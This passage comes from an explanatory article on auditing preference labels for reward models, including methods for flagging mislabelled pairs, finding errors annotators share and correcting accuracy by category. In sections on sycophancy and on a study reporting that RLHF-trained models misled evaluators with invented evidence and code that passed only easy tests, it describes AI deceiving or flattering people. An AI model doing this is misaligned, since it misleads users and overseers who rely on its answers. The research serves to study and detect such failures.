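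The auditor should therefore record which response wins and how many people agree. Writing two clarifications for each underspecified prompt, one for each plausible reading, also helps. With only one clarification, agreement on the PostgreSQL pair would rise to about 80%, and the losing votes would look like mistakes.

### Limits of the test

Supplying facts can reveal which answer the researcher expects. Annotators who read a note that Mars has two moons can tell where the mistake is, and may choose response 1 to please the researcher. Adding notes on several claims from both responses, including correct ones, would make this less likely. Supplying facts also won't always end the disagreement, since a pair often has more than one cause of it. For example, someone who knows how many moons Mars has may still prefer the friendlier answer.

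New annotators can show how each change affects the labels in a category, but not whether a particular person would withdraw a label. To learn that, the auditor has to return to the original annotators with the facts and give them enough time to reconsider. This probably underestimates label errors, because some annotators may defend their first answer out of pride.

No controlled trial of the full test seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark whose annotators judged each pair by an explicit written criterion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701, which is high for preference labels. But *Omni-Reward* removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators couldn't reach a consensus. The annotators were also a small group of PhD students. The same pairs weren't also labelled without the criteria,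 so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the clearer task.

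## Using models to flag labels that are probably wrong

Checking a dataset's existing labels by collecting more is expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that measuring the split of opinion on a single pair to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 35 labels if people split 90:10 and 97 if they split evenly. Most preference datasets have one label per pair. A model can screen these labels cheaply by learning their general pattern and picking out those that don't fit it.

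Confident learning and preference strength both work with one label per pair. A third method, confusion matrices, requires several annotators per pair but can also estimate how reliable each annotator is.

### Confident learning

Northcutt and Jiang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, designed their method for ordinary classification. For a preference pair, the two possible labels are "first response better" and "second response better", and the basic steps are as follows:

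1. Split the pairs into five parts, train a model on four of them and predict the labels of the fifth. Repeat until every pair has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
2. For each label j, compute a threshold t_j, which is the average probability that the models gave to j on the pairs labelled j.
3. Flag a pair labelled i if the predicted probability of the other label j is at least t_j. If both probabilities reach their thresholds, the higher one counts.
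4. Rank the flagged pairs, starting with those whose recorded label is least probable. The share of flagged pairs gives a rough estimate of the error rate.

The thresholds come from the whole dataset, which can hide a weak category. Suppose the models give the recorded label an average probability of 0.90 on 96% of the pairs. The other 4% are legal questions on which people split 60:40, and the models predict exactly that split. The average probability of the recorded label is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on legal questions, and the threshold is

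0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.52 = 0.88

No legal pair has a probability above 0.60 for either label, so confident learning flags none of them, although two annotators would agree on only 52% of them. The threshold would be 0.52 if the whole dataset were like the legal questions, or if an auditor computed a separate threshold for each category. The method would then flag every minority label among the legal pairs, 40% of the total, even if every annotator had read carefully.

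The best recent test of the method's accuracy used document images. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares the flags from Cleanlab, the main software for confident learning, with a manual review of 40,000 pages. The review found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of pages. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on which of eleven models supplied the predictions, and flagged less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Preference labels are more subjective than document types, so there is little reason to expect better results on them.

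### The estimate of 3.58% noise in HelpSteer

In their paper on optimal transport, Pan and colleagues estimate that 3.58% of the labels in HelpSteer, the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, are noisy. They got this figure from Cleanlab, which flagged 1,013 of 28,264 samples, rather than from their transport method. The estimate looks surprisingly low given that the initial helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, the dataset's successor, had a kappa of only 0.465.

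Both figures can be right, because kappa counts every disagreement between two people, while a label is flagged only when a model confidently predicts a different one. Pan and colleagues also simplified the labels. HelpSteer's annotators scored single responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the appendix describes converting each score to 1 if it was above the median and 0 otherwise. If the median was 3, scores of 0 and 3 for the same response would both become 0, despite the large disagreement.

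HelpSteer's labels also seem to have been hard to predict. With 20% of the training labels deliberately flipped, a standard model explained only 8.7% of the variance in HelpSteer's test labels, compared with 64.2% for PKU-SafeRLHF. A model that predicts so poorly will rarely contradict a label with confidence. The low estimate for PKU-SafeRLHF, 1.44%, is therefore better evidence of consistent labels than the 3.58% for HelpSteer.

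A third possible reason is that one label was much more common than the other. The published errors imply a variance of about 0.091 in HelpSteer's test labels. If those labels are all 0 or 1, about 10% belong to the rarer class, so a model that always predicted the common class would contradict only that 10%. This imbalance also lowers kappa, even when raw agreement is high.

Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF, but this figure is also hard to interpret. The analysis covered 321,600 samples, about twice the 160,000 pairs in the training data, so it probably treated each response as a separate sample labelled "chosen" or "rejected". A good response can be rejected because the other one was better, and a model given only the rejected response may predict "chosen" even though the label is correct.

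Pan and colleagues use the estimate to decide how much data to discard. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label r_i with the model's prediction r̂_j for every sample j, at a cost of

‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

where z is a text embedding and ℓ is the loss. It finds the cheapest way to match a fraction κ of the data, and the unmatched samples drop out of training. They set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate. A label is expensive to match if it contradicts the predictions for similar texts, so a correct label in a rare category can drop out if the model predicts that category badly.

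On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. However, the experiments flipped labels at rates that depended only on whether the label was 0 or 1, so they don't show whether the method can find a prompt category with unusually many errors. Pan and colleagues also cite Cleanlab's low estimates of label error as a reason to treat the original labels as ground truth, so any errors that Cleanlab missed are in the test data too.

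### Preference strength across several reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels, each in a different random order. For every pair, they averaged the gap between the score of the chosen response and that of the rejected one:

μ = (1/M) Σ [r_m(chosen) − r_m(rejected)]

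Here M is the number of models. A clearly negative μ suggests that the label is wrong, and a μ near zero suggests a close call. In one example, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of useful advice, and μ was −5.86. For two similar questions about a running routine, μ was 0.0027.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative μ, even though the models had trained on those labels, which normally makes a model more likely to reproduce them. To check the flags, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set and sorted the pairs by μ into groups of 500. The original label matched GPT-4's choice for 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest μ, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the highest group. If GPT-4's labels were right, most of the original labels in the lowest group were wrong, but the 16.4% figure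 doesn't apply to every pair with a negative μ.

The only results by category separate harmful prompts from ordinary requests for help. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels with the lowest μ, trained a language model on the result and had GPT-4-turbo compare it with a model trained on the original labels. The new model won 66 and lost 10 of 100 comparisons on harmful prompts, but won 20 and lost 20 on requests for help. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful prompts may have noisier labels, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how many labels were wrong in each category.

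Lin and colleagues then tested the absolute score gap, which ignores which response the annotator chose. They had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on less than 40% of pairs and matched the original labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it gave the same answer every time on over 50% of pairs and matched 83% of the labels. A small gap can identify close calls but not wrong labels. The evidence is mixed even for close calls, since Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models were most confident on the MultiPref pairs where people disagreed most. GPT-4's repeated answers also measure the consistency of one model, which may differ from agreement between people.

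If 58% of the labels in a category are wrong, as in the earlier example, all ten models in an ensemble trained on those labels may learn the wrong order and flag the correct labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) also tested six publicly available reward models instead of an ensemble trained on the dataset being cleaned. They removed a pair or flipped its label when more than half of the six models scored the rejected response higher. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data and used a separate reward model to score its responses.

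| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove flagged pairs | Flip flagged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Of the 13 cleaning methods that Yeh and Li compared, removing the pairs flagged by a majority vote of six reward models had the highest average score on all four datasets. Flipping the labels on those pairs instead was worse than no cleaning on three of the datasets, perhaps because many of the flagged labels had been right. The scores are somewhat biased towards methods that use the vote, since the reward model that judged the results may rate responses similarly to the six used for flagging. These results don't show which prompt categories the removed pairs came from.

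### Annotator confusion matrices

The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's mistakes together. It needs several labels per pair and a record of who gave each one. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapt it to preference data with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. The calculation has four steps:

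1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. For each annotator j, estimate a confusion matrix C, whose entry C_tk is the probability that the annotator gives label k when the true label is t. Also estimate π_t, the share of pairs whose true label is t.
3. For each pair, recalculate the probability that the true label is t. It is proportional to π_t multiplied by the C_tk of every annotator who labelled the pair, where k is the label that annotator gave.
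4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose two annotators who are each right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 95% of the time chooses B. If we ignore ties and assume A and B are equally likely beforehand, the weight for A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 and the weight for B is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. There is therefore an 89% probability that B is the true label, although the majority chose A.

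Huang and colleagues applied this to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The method labelled 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, up from 12% on both when every annotator had equal weight. They dropped the ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. In a test with Llama 3 on MultiPref, the trained model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. These figures suggest that simple voting misses many close calls, but Huang and colleagues don't report results by prompt category.

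Huang and colleagues score an annotator's reliability by averaging three probabilities of giving the correct label, one for each possible correct label. Someone who always gives the same label would score 0.33, so MultiPref's average of 0.646 is not as low as it may seem. Many of the lowest scores came from people who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first labels as coming from one person, all the second labels as coming from another, and so on. These six substitute annotators differed in their scoring habits, but this could also happen if the later labels came mainly from pairs that had already caused disagreement.

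For an audit by category, one confusion matrix per annotator isn't enough. An annotator may be excellent on recipes and poor on law, but MultiPref has about 184 labels per annotator, so a category with 4% of the pairs would have about seven. That is far too few to estimate a separate matrix. An alternative called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β:

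P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% when β is 0.1. The auditor could average β over the pairs in each category to find which categories are hardest to label. But like Dawid-Skene, GLAD can't detect errors that most annotators share, and it assumes that every pair has a true label.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, reject that last assumption because people can legitimately prefer different responses. In their model, a careful annotator's label is a random draw from the population's preferences, and a careless annotator picks either response with equal probability. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A and annotators are careless 20% of the time. B will then receive 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34% of the labels, with 24 of those 34 percentage points coming from careful annotators.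 If a model flags every label for B, about 71% of the flagged labels will be careful, sincere choices. Distributional reward models don't separate carelessness from sincere disagreement either.

### From flags to an error rate

Even a fairly accurate flagger can mislead someone comparing categories. Suppose a flagger catches 80% of wrong labels and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. In a category of 1,000 pairs with a 5% error rate, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong labels and 95 of the 950 good ones, so only 30% of its flags are right. In a category of the same size with a 25% error rate, it flags 200 wrong labels and 75 good ones, so 73% of its flags are right.

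Flipping every flagged label in the first category would fix 40 labels but introduce 95 new errors, raising the error rate from 5% to 10.5%. In the second category, it would lower the error rate from 25% to 12.5%.

If the auditor knows how often the flagger is right, the usual correction turns the share of flagged labels into an estimate of the error rate:

error rate = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

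Here c is the share of wrong labels that the flagger catches, and f is the share of good labels that it wrongly flags. For the first category, this gives (13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 5%, which is correct. But c and f usually come from the whole dataset and may differ in a rare category. The last two rows below show what happens if the auditor still uses 80% and 10%. All the numbers are invented.

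| Category | True error rate | Wrong labels caught | Good labels flagged | Total flagged | Flags that are right | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, few errors | 5% | 80% | 10% | 13.5% | 30% | 5% |
| Common, many errors | 25% | 80% | 10% | 27.5% | 73% | 25% |
| Rare, unusual good answers | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% | 17% | 19% |
| Rare, model unsure | 25% | 40% | 5% | 13.75% | 73% | 5% |

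In the third row, the model misclassifies unusual but good answers as bad, so its false flags double and the estimate is almost four times too high. In the fourth row, its confidence is rarely high enough to flag anything, as with the legal questions in the confident-learning example. The auditor would conclude that the category with 25% errors is the reliable one.

Better statistics can't solve this without more information. As Pan, Yang and colleagues point out in *CleanRM* (2026), the error rates for individual samples generally can't be determined from noisy labels alone. If the true label of an item is 1 with probability p*, the recorded label is 1 with probability

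p = (1 − μ − ν)p* + ν

where μ is the chance that a true 1 becomes a 0, and ν the chance that a true 0 becomes a 1. A p of 60% could mean a 60:40 split with no errors, or a clear answer that annotators get wrong 40% of the time. *CleanRM* therefore uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate μ and ν, and then corrects the training loss. It works with ratings of single responses, such as likes, but the same problem applies to pairs.

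An auditor needs a hand-checked sample from each category. It should include unflagged pairs, because checking only the flagged ones would miss any errors the model didn't flag. The checkers need enough time and access to the facts, and they shouldn't see the original label or the flag.

In the third category above, with 230 of 1,000 pairs flagged, someone might check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs and find 9 and 1 wrong labels. The estimated error rate is

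0.23 × 18% + 0.77 × 2% = 5.7%

with a standard error of about 2 points. That is enough to rule out 19%. A random sample of 100 pairs would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the flags make the check only slightly more precise. They are more useful for finding individual errors in a large category. If a category has only 150 pairs, the auditor can simply have someone check them all.

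## Finding categories where annotators agree on the worse answer

A hand-checked sample is the only method described so far that can find shared errors, mistakes that most annotators make in the same direction. Suppose that in half the pairs of a coding category, the program that looks better has a hidden bug and 90% of annotators choose it. In the other half, 90% choose the right program. Two annotators agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs in each half. Half of all labels in this category are wrong, yet an auditor would see the same agreement as in a category where each label has a 10% chance of being wrong.

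On the pairs with a hidden bug, a single label is wrong 90% of the time and the majority vote of five labels is wrong 99% of the time, so collecting more labels doesn't help. Annotators also remain consistent when they label the same pair again, and a reward model trained on these labels may flag the correct ones as errors.

To find errors that annotators share, an auditor needs reference labels from a more trustworthy procedure, such as running tests, checking facts or asking experts with enough time. These labels are expensive, so it helps to know which categories to check first.

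### Where annotators are likely to share an error

Annotators agree on the worse answer when its mistake is hard to see and some visible feature makes it look better. If they can't tell which answer is right and nothing else separates the two, they guess, and agreement falls.

| Prompt category | Why annotators miss mistakes | What they may go by instead |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program fails only on unusual inputs | Tidy formatting, comments, success on a simple test |
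| Mathematics | One step in a fluent solution is wrong | Neat layout and a firm conclusion |
| Specialist facts | Checking takes training or a search | Confident wording |
| Long answers | There are more claims than time to check them | Length |
| Prompts stating a mistaken belief | The belief sounds plausible | Agreement and flattery |

The evidence is strongest for the rows on confident wording and agreement with the user, while the row on mathematics is mostly an inference from the others. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people preferred longer answers until the text started to repeat itself. It also cites Kabir and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human-written ones. Although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, people preferred them 39% of the time, apparently because of their wordy and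 chatty style.

Lambert adds that the opening of an answer can influence the choice too much. He considers habits of length and formatting easier to detect and correct than excessive agreement with the user. An auditor can measure length and count headings without knowing which answer is correct, but must know whether the user was right to detect misplaced agreement.

### Confident wording and missed factual errors

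Hosking and colleagues tested whether people miss more errors in confident text. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different hidden instructions, such as to sound cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 texts, a second rated overall quality and a third rated how assertive each text was. The researchers then checked 300 texts themselves. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

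| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short, simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

For cautious texts, the crowdworkers' rate was more than half the researchers' rate. For authoritative texts, it was less than a tenth.

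The researchers' percentages fit 14 errors in 57 authoritative texts and 6 in 48 cautious ones. That difference could be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that authoritative texts contained more errors. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on the authoritative texts is far too large to be chance. But Hosking and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased.

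The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and median pay was just over £13 an hour, which suggests they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. That is little time to check two product descriptions for seven kinds of error, so access to a search engine may not help annotators much unless they also get time to use it.

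High agreement did not reveal the missed errors, because when most people overlook an error, they agree that the text has none. In an earlier experiment with 900 texts, the crowdworkers had what Hosking and colleagues call good agreement on factual errors, at 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another measure corrected for chance.

Judging a single text is a different task from choosing between two. Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, which suggests that confidence affects choices too, but people may also perceive good answers as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues didn't test this directly by pairing a confident wrong answer with a cautious right one.

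### Prompts that state a mistaken belief

A language model is sycophantic when it tends to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the origin of this tendency in the helpfulness labels of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the annotators' choices from these features with a logistic regression.

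The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

A response that matches the user's beliefs may be correct, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid ones by having a language model judge each user's claim and how far each response supported it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more supportive than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less supportive.

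| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much weaker when the user was wrong on a moral question than when the user was right on a factual one, which suggests that annotators don't reward flattery everywhere. In Chatbot Arena, the preference was strongest when the user's moral claim was invalid. An auditor therefore can't assume that an error annotators share in one dataset will appear in the same category in another.

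These margins aren't error rates, because the more supportive response can also be better for other reasons, and the labels for invalid moral claims came from a language model. The model's judgments of responses matched the human majority on 275 of 299 test items, which is good, but it could still make systematic mistakes on moral questions. The paper's table also omits mistaken factual claims, which are the easiest kind to check against a source.

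Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, which may explain the result there. Lambert describes an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses, given the risk of sycophancy. But Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations, so prompt authorship alone can't explain the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point instead to the whole setting, including who the annotators are and what they are asked to do.

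Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people choose a false answer when it is well written. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by the probability that the language model Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each one, crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and a response that argued for the misconception. To make the false responses persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five people judged each pair without access to the internet.

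The crowdworkers usually preferred the response that corrected the misconception, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human labels, preferred the false response on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. With about 33 misconceptions per level, the standard error of that figure is about 9 percentage points.

The crowdworkers didn't hold the beliefs in question, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They were judging which argument was more convincing. The user who wrote the prompt could be even more likely to prefer the same false response, but this experiment didn't measure that.

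Some of the reference labels are also debatable. The hardest misconceptions include the claims that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss and that the Weight Watchers programme is sensible. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of their misconceptions may be true, which matters most at the difficulty level where people and the reward model did worst.

### Answers that people check and still get wrong

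In the studies so far, annotators had little time or no means of checking answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people more time and more means of checking in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For a reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, after seeing a model's answer and its argument. For a programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

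The evaluators saw answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained two reading models, one with a reward model built from earlier human judgments of the same task and the other with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

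| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness, and the evaluators put similar effort into both sets of answers. The trained reading models supported wrong answers with better-chosen or invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own three to five tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

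Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these increases in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. The increases are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

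The first column is more useful for finding unreliable categories because it doesn't depend on that training. Even before the training, paid and experienced evaluators accepted 30% of wrong programs and over 40% of wrong answers to reading questions.

Wen and colleagues also report figures that allow a test for shared errors. On the programming task, the correlation between two evaluators' judgments was 0.63, while the correlation between an evaluator's judgment and actual correctness was only 0.49. If the evaluators had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two of them would have been the product of their correlations with correctness:

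0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24

The evaluators therefore agreed far more than correct answers alone would explain. One likely reason is that they wrote similar tests. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The disputed training may have also increased agreement, since it rewarded programs for passing easy tests.

An auditor can run the same comparison in any category that has several labels per pair and some reference labels. If annotators agree with each other much more than their agreement with the reference labels would predict, they share errors. Wen and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, so an auditor shouldn't apply the study's rates to new data, but the comparison still works.

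### Trained annotators compared with the public

If annotators miss errors because they lack training, better-trained people should often give the opposite label. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of responses from a 13-billion-parameter Chinese model. One group was highly educated in-house annotators who had completed several rounds of training, and the other was people hired from the general public. Both groups could choose either response or call a tie.

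The groups gave the same judgment on 70% of pairs and opposite judgments on 4.5% (about nine pairs). On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner. When the researchers counted only judgments that named a winner, agreement rose to 77% and opposite judgments to 6.5%, but they don't explain how they treated pairs that only one group called a tie.

The comparison includes no reference labels, so nobody knows which group was right on the nine pairs, or how often both were wrong on the pairs where they agreed. Training seemed to reverse few labels, but the two groups may have followed the same cues. The paper's main text calls the trained group "domain experts", but its appendix describes them as more like skilled general annotators than, say, mathematicians.

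The prompts covered subjects including general knowledge, logical reasoning, tables and mathematics, but Yan and colleagues do not report results by subject. Nine reversals spread evenly over the 209 pairs would be a minor problem. If all nine were among 30 mathematics pairs, the groups would contradict each other on 30% of those pairs. An auditor who repeats the comparison should therefore sample enough pairs from each category and have someone use evidence to settle the reversals.

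### Obtaining reference labels

The right procedure depends on what makes an answer correct, and each has a limit.

| Prompt category | Procedure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Run both programs on many tests, including unusual inputs | Which is better if both pass or both fail |
| Mathematics | Solve the problem independently, then check each response's steps | Which correct explanation is clearer |
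| Specialist facts | Have an expert check the claims against sources | Questions on which good sources conflict |
| Long answers | List the claims that matter to the user and check each one | How to weigh a small error against better coverage |
| Prompts stating a mistaken belief | Check the user's claim before reading the responses | Claims about values |

Both tasks in Wen and colleagues' study came with labels of this kind. The programming problems had an average of 34 tests each. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each reading question. The study's evaluators had three or ten minutes.

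For each category, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Collect at least three labels per pair and pick pairs at random from those on which all the annotators agreed.
2. Remove the original labels and any model scores, and put the responses in random order.
3. Apply the procedure for that category, and record the evidence along with the verdict.
4. Allow four verdicts: the first response is better, the second is better, they are equally good or bad, or the evidence doesn't settle it.
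5. Count a label as overturned only if the evidence favours the response that the annotators rejected.

The fourth step matters because, as Lambert points out, the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, and a reward model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. If two programs both fail, the annotators may have had good reason to prefer the one closer to working.

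An auditor should also decide beforehand how much correctness counts. If the guidelines also reward comments and coding style, as HelpSteer3-Preference's did, a failed test doesn't prove that an annotator broke the rules, but it does show that the labels are unsuitable for training a reward model to recognize working code.

Unanimous pairs deserve a sample of their own because people tend to trust them most. Filters that drop pairs with disagreement keep all of these, and a developer who relabels only contested pairs never looks at them again. They also provide a sharp test. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the share of unanimous pairs on which all three annotators are wrong is

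η³ / (η³ + (1 − η)³)

If three annotators each choose the worse answer with probability η, and their errors are independent, then about 0.1% of their unanimous labels will be wrong when η is 10%, and about 7% when η is 30%. A much higher share of wrong labels among unanimous pairs is a sign of shared errors.

### A check of 200 unanimous coding pairs

In an invented example, a coding category has 2,000 pairs, each labelled by three annotators, who are unanimous on 1,400 pairs. Pairwise agreement is 80%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 11% if mistakes are independent. The auditor runs the tests on randomly chosen unanimous pairs until she has 200 in which one program passes every test and the other fails. In 36 of the 200, all three annotators had chosen the failing program.

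The estimated error rate is 36/200 = 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 24% by Wilson's method. If each annotator erred independently 11% of the time, all three would be wrong on only 0.2% of unanimous pairs. The auditor would then expect to overturn fewer than one of the 200 labels, so independent errors at that rate can't explain the 36 overturned.

The 18% applies only to unanimous pairs in which one program passes the tests and the other fails. If 1,000 of the 1,400 are like this, about 180 have the wrong label, with a plausible range of 133 to 239. Pairs in which both programs pass or both fail need a different check.

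The auditor can then look for the cue that misled the annotators by dividing the same 200 pairs according to which program is longer:

| Working program is | Pairs | Annotators chose the failing program | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 88 | 6 | 7% |
| Shorter | 112 | 30 | 27% |

The annotators' error rate was almost four times as high when the failing program was longer. This suggests they took length as a sign of quality, though longer programs may also have had more comments or handled more obvious cases. Reading the 30 programs should help separate these explanations. Comparing only the chosen programs would be misleading, because longer programs might also be correct more often.

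Even a check that overturns no labels puts a likely upper limit on the error rate. If tests overturn none of 200 labels, the error rate among such pairs is probably below 1.5%. With 50 labels, the same result would only rule out rates above about 6%, which may not be low enough for a category where mistakes are dangerous.

### When the experts disagree

Some categories have no test that can show which answer is worse. If experts provide the reference labels instead, at least two should judge each pair without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose two lawyers check 100 unanimous pairs on legal questions. Both uphold 70 labels, both overturn 12, and they disagree about 18. The error rate is then at least 12%, and up to 30% if every disputed label is wrong. Reporting this range is safer than dropping the 18 pairs, which would give 12/82, or about 15%, and make the result look more certain than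 it is.

The lawyers should next exchange their evidence and explain what they disagree about. If one of them has overlooked a statute, they may then agree on which answer is worse. The auditor should keep both their first and final verdicts, because the final ones are no longer independent and one lawyer may have deferred to the other's seniority. Experts with the same training can also make the same mistakes, so a third expert who sees neither verdict can check some of the pairs on which the first two agreed.

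If the facts are clear and the lawyers still prefer different responses, the pair is ambiguous, and the auditor shouldn't count it as a label error. One lawyer might value a complete answer and the other a short one that tells the tenant what to do first. Sometimes the lawyers disagree because the prompt leaves out a necessary fact. If a tenant asks about withholding rent without naming a country, an English lawyer and a German one may prefer opposite responses and both be correct. Adding the country to the prompt would then improve the label more than hiring a third lawyer.

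## Testing the reward model on suspect and rare categories

A reward model may learn the right order in a category despite noisy labels, and it may fail in a category whose labels are fine, so label reliability alone doesn't show how well the model does. The usual check is to break down accuracy on held-out pairs by category. This check is least trustworthy where labels are least reliable, because the held-out labels come from the same annotators as the training labels.

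### When the test labels are wrong

Suppose a fraction e of the test labels in a category are flipped at random, and the reward model picks the better response with probability a. It matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

In this invented example, the errors reverse the order of two categories:

| Category | True accuracy | Flipped test labels | Measured accuracy |
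|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 90% | 25% | 70% |
| Recipes | 75% | 5% | 72.5% |

A developer going by the last column would try to improve the model on legal questions, although it is much worse on recipes.

If the label error rate e is known, the formula can be rearranged to give the true accuracy, a = (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e). In practice, the auditor has to estimate e from a hand-checked sample. If 25 of 100 checked legal labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for e runs from about 17% to 34%. Putting those limits into the formula gives a true accuracy between 81% and 114%, so the auditor learns very little from the correction. The same 100 pairs are more useful as a test set. If the reward model picks the better response on 90 of them, the standard error of its accuracy is only 3 percentage points.

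The formula also assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. If annotators share an error and the model has learned it, wrong labels raise measured accuracy, and knowing e is not enough to detect this. Suppose 25% of the legal labels are wrong, and the model matches 90% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones. Its measured accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 80% = 87.5%, but it picks the better response only 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20% = 72.5% of the time.

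An auditor needs reference labels to compare categories. The labeled pairs should be a random sample of each category, including pairs that annotators disagreed on, and the reward model shouldn't have trained on any of them.

### What accuracy means for ambiguous pairs

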